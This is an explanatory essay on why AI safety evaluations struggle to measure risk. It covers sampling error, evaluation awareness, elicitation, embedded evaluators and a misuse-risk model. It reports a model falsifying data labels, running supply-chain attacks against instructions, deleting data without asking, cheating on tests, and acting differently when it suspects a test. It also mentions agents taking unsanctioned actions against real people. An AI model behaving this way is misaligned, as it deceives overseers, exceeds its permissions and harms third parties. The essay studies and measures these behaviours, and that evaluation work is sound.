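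Three days were enough for tens of thousands of runs. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. When the instructions included an explanation of the harm false labels would do, it falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, which gives a 95 percent upper bound on the rate of 0.015 percent by the 3/*n* rule.

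Apollo nevertheless concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about how well Astra follows its developers' intentions, because the testing period was short and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo had used six simulated environments. With more time, it could have built others, but another 10,000 runs of the same task would only have made the 0.17 percent estimate more precise.

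Building a test can take much longer than running it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into the network, but that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI tested a pre-release version but published its findings two weeks after OpenAI released the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

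Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the older GPT-6 Astra also broke in on every run it completed. That result came out almost three months after OpenAI decided to release the model. The median run took 42.6 hours, so even if the network had been ready in September, running many copies at once would still have taken about two days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, asks for outside testing of models that could pose large-scale risks. Before release, companies have to submit a safety report that should cover external evaluations, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says a company can be exempt from independent evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to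 one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Companies might need the second exemption just when uncertainty is greatest, because few people may be qualified to test for a new kind of risk. Even when evaluators are available, how much they can learn depends on how early the company gives them the model.

### A biology trial overtaken by new models

Some studies take months, however much money the tester has. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The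 participants worked alone for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial did not show that the models helped, but it could not rule out that they more than doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People who used the models generally got further through the steps of each task, which suggests that the models may have helped.

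A larger trial would give a more precise answer. It would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. But the paper appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began and the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Even GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from the newest models.

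If an analyst applies the trial to a newer model, the variance of the error is

*σ*²/*n* + *τ*²

Here *σ*²/*n* is the sampling variance with *n* participants, and *τ*² is the variance of the analyst's beliefs about how the new model differs from those in the trial. Only *σ*²/*n* shrinks as *n* grows. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, the variance of the models' estimated effect on the core tasks was about 0.10 on a logarithmic scale. If the analyst's uncertainty about the newer model has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale (a factor of about 1.65 either way), quadrupling the number of participants would reduce the total variance from about 0.35 to 0.27, or by about a fifth. A trial of the newer model could reduce the variance further, but it too would probably finish after the company had moved on to another model.

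OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without waiting for such a trial. As a precaution, it treated the model's biological capability as "High", and acknowledged that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion.

### What different observers can see

Someone who sees only a model's answers can measure how often it misbehaves, but has to guess why. The model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out an answer, may give some indication. A researcher who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can also study its internal workings. Usage logs record what people ask the model to do.

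The table compares four observers of GPT-6 Astra.

| Observer | What they could observe | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weights, reasoning, training data, logs, and the model without safeguards | No records of public use before release |
| AISI | Outputs and reasoning, with cyber classifiers off | Simulated surroundings and limited time |
| Apollo Research | Outputs for three days and reasoning for two | No reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison |
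| The public | Outputs with safeguards on, and published reports | No weights, private logs or model without safeguards |

AISI's test of Astra before its release shows why access to a model without safeguards matters. AISI placed the model in simulations of difficult security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are supposed to block such attacks.

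Suppose the classifiers stop 99 percent of such attacks. An outsider testing the public version would see a rate of about 0.3 percent, and could not tell whether the model rarely attacks or the classifiers usually stop it. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights or the classifiers failed. But an analyst forecasting ordinary use needs the rate with the classifiers on, so neither test can replace the other.

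Outsiders also depend on what companies publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their evaluations with particular organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. The same uncertainty could therefore be reducible for an institute but not for an independent researcher with the same budget.

### Evaluators inside the companies

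In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same and to give the evaluators access like that of employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six large companies also signed a White House document that month, promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The commitments are voluntary.

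OpenAI had already tried a limited version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

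Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay for the work and already had a business partnership with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

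In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can tell the public about any removals.

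OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, relevant training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. One of Apollo's aims is to learn whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers.

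An evaluator who saw only a model's outputs would have to infer the effects of training from them. Training records let Apollo reduce its uncertainty about those effects more than the public can. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

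Four months is about forty times as long as Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra before its release. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, so a four-month assessment of one model could finish after its successor was in use. Findings about how the company trains and monitors its models might remain useful for longer if its methods do not change.

### Models that recognise a test

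Embedded evaluators still have to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and misbehaves at a rate *s* in those. When it does not suspect a test, as in ordinary use, its rate is *r*. The measured rate is then

(1 − *a*)*r* + *as*

This differs from *r* by *a*(*r* − *s*), an error that does not depend on the number of tests.

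At its highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6 percent of Apollo's samples. If it recognised half of its tests and never misbehaved in those, the 0.17 percent rate of false labels would correspond to about 0.34 percent in ordinary use, which is still low. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If Astra recognised 99 percent of its tests, the rate in ordinary use would be 17 percent.

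OpenAI tried to make a test more realistic by replaying real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. Another language model simulated software tools' responses, and a monitor rated how severe any misbehaviour was. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, while Sol received 73. If the flags were independent, the standard errors of these counts would be about 6 and 9, so chance alone probably does not explain the difference.

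Astra also voiced awareness of a test more often, in 9.6 percent of replays compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. The figure was 0.76 percent in the original work, which came from several models. If recognising the test prevented a serious flag in 1 percent of the replays where a model voiced awareness, Astra would have received about 86 flags and Sol about 88 without this effect.

That assumption is pessimistic, because 1 percent is many times the overall rate of serious flags. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags. This is evidence against awareness as the explanation, but the exclusion would miss tasks in which a model was aware and didn't voice it. In a separate check, a language model compared each replay with the original and tried to pick the real one. It chose the replay 42.6 percent of the time, close to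 the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the replays were fairly realistic, at least to that model.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's security exercise might be a simulation, and AISI does not know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that the exercise was a simulation, the test would overstate the danger. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

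Making a test more realistic may also make it more dangerous. OpenAI explains that, in an earlier exercise, AISI gave agents live internet access to create conditions closer to those of a human attacker. AISI later found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Test instructions may also differ from those in ordinary use. In AISI results that OpenAI published with the release, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The standard errors are small, at about 1.5 and 0.3 percentage points. However, an analyst predicting behaviour in ordinary use would also need to know how clearly users write their instructions, and more runs with AISI's wording would not provide that information.

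### Underestimating what a model can do

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, such as improving its instructions and tools or giving it more computing time. If they do too little, repeating the test gives a more precise estimate of a score that understates what the model can do.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and cost $168. A limit of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of the runs before they succeeded. In earlier tests, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached a limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. Raising the limit is feasible for a tester who can pay for it, and would reveal more than repeating the test at the same limit.

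Refusals can also hide a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on 60 questions about practical biology, below the expert baseline of 80 percent. Because it had refused many of the questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted refusals as successes, which was 90 percent. Repeating the questions would not show where between 63 and 90 percent the model's ability lies, but a developer could get a better estimate by testing a version without refusal training.

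When a test measures what people can do with a model, the result also depends on their skill at using it. In the biology trial, 40 percent of the people with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues think the trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve, although participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

Some faults in a test make a model look more capable than it is. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a mistake in its network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A thirteenth success by GPT-6.2 Astra would not have shown how much easier these conditions made the task. Cheating can also inflate a score, and AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat.

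### Data from use after release

Once people use a model, its developer can observe the behaviour that tests only imitate. OpenAI monitors all the work GPT-6 Astra does with tools for customers. If serious flags were as common in real tasks as in the replays, at 0.063 percent, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4 percent of its value. OpenAI could also learn from the logs what people ask for. But monitors may miss some misbehaviour, and more data would not correct this.

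Data that a company can collect only after releasing a model come too late to inform the release decision, but can still inform later ones, such as whether to restrict access or release a successor. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has less use for these data than a company that runs the model on its own computers.

Releasing a model in stages provides some data earlier. OpenAI restricted Astra's use inside the company at first, then made it more widely available to staff. But employees are unlikely to behave like the criminals a misuse study is about. A small public release would be more representative, but it would expose people to some of the risk the company is trying to measure.

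Outsiders usually learn less than the company does. The EU's code asks companies to report serious incidents to regulators, and to do so within two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure. To turn a count of incidents into a rate, the regulator also needs to know how often people used the model, and the company holds that information.

### Four inputs to a model of misuse risk

An analyst may want to forecast how many attempts at one kind of cyberattack will succeed in the year after a model's release. Let *λ* be the expected number of attempts and *p*₀ the chance that an attempt succeeds without the AI model. Help from the model multiplies this chance by *u*. With its safeguards on, the released model gives this help in a share *c* of attempts, which is its rate of harmful behaviour in use. The probability that an attempt succeeds is then

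*p* = *p*₀ × [1 + *c*(*u* − 1)]

and the expected number of successes is *λp*.

Suppose *p*₀ is 5 percent, *λ* is 10 or 30, *u* is 1 or 3, and *c* is 10 or 50 percent. The analyst considers the two values of each input equally likely, treats the inputs as independent, and expects the number of attempts to follow a Poisson distribution with mean *λ*. The number of successes in the year then has a mean of 1.3 and a variance of about 1.9. The costs and most of the dates in the table are illustrative, but the eight months for a trial is based on Hong and colleagues' experience. The last column gives the share of the variance in the year's successes that a perfect study of each input alone would remove.

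| Input | Source of uncertainty | Study | Cost | Results | Access needed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (*λ*) | Missing knowledge, and choices attackers have yet to make | Combine records from police, insurers and companies | $200,000 | In 6 months | Confidential incident records | 22% |
| Help the model gives (*u*) | Missing knowledge | Randomised trial with and without the model | $600,000 | In 8 months | Model without safeguards | 5% |
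| Rate of harmful behaviour in use (*c*) | Missing knowledge about the model and its users | Review a sample of real conversations | $100,000 | 2 months after release | Usage logs | 2% |
| Outcome of one attempt | Chance, given the other inputs | None before the attempt | None | After the attempt | None | 0% |

Knowing *λ*, *u* and *c* exactly would remove 33 percent of the variance. The other 67 percent comes from chance in the number of attempts and their outcomes. For a single attempt, knowing *u* and *c* would remove only about 0.7 percent of the variance.

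If the company must decide on the release in three months, none of these studies will finish in time, even though $900,000 would pay for all of them. If it can wait nine months, the incident records and the trial could remove up to 28 percent of the variance, but the usage logs would still not exist. The developer could estimate *c* earlier by replaying realistic requests, but evaluation awareness might distort the result. The incident records could also mislead the analyst if the release attracts new attackers.

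Researchers have begun to use similar calculations for real risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine attack scenarios. It uses data on cyber threats, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. It estimates how much AI adds to that risk by linking measurable indicators to the factors in each scenario, using estimates from nine cybersecurity experts and from language models. It then combines the estimates by repeated simulation, as in a nuclear probabilistic risk assessment.

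OpenAI decides on safeguards by comparing what a model can do with fixed thresholds, under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities. This does not require predicting attackers' decisions or estimating how many attacks they will attempt per year, but it also does not give an expected number of successful attacks.

Experts can estimate *u* before a trial has finished, but their estimates may be wrong. In a study linked to the biology trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a ratio of 2.25. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The trial was too small to rule out a ratio of 2.25, but the forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. Analysts who have only such forecasts should give *u* a wide distribution. Drawing thousands of values from that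 distribution shows how uncertainty about *u* affects the total risk, but does not reduce that uncertainty.
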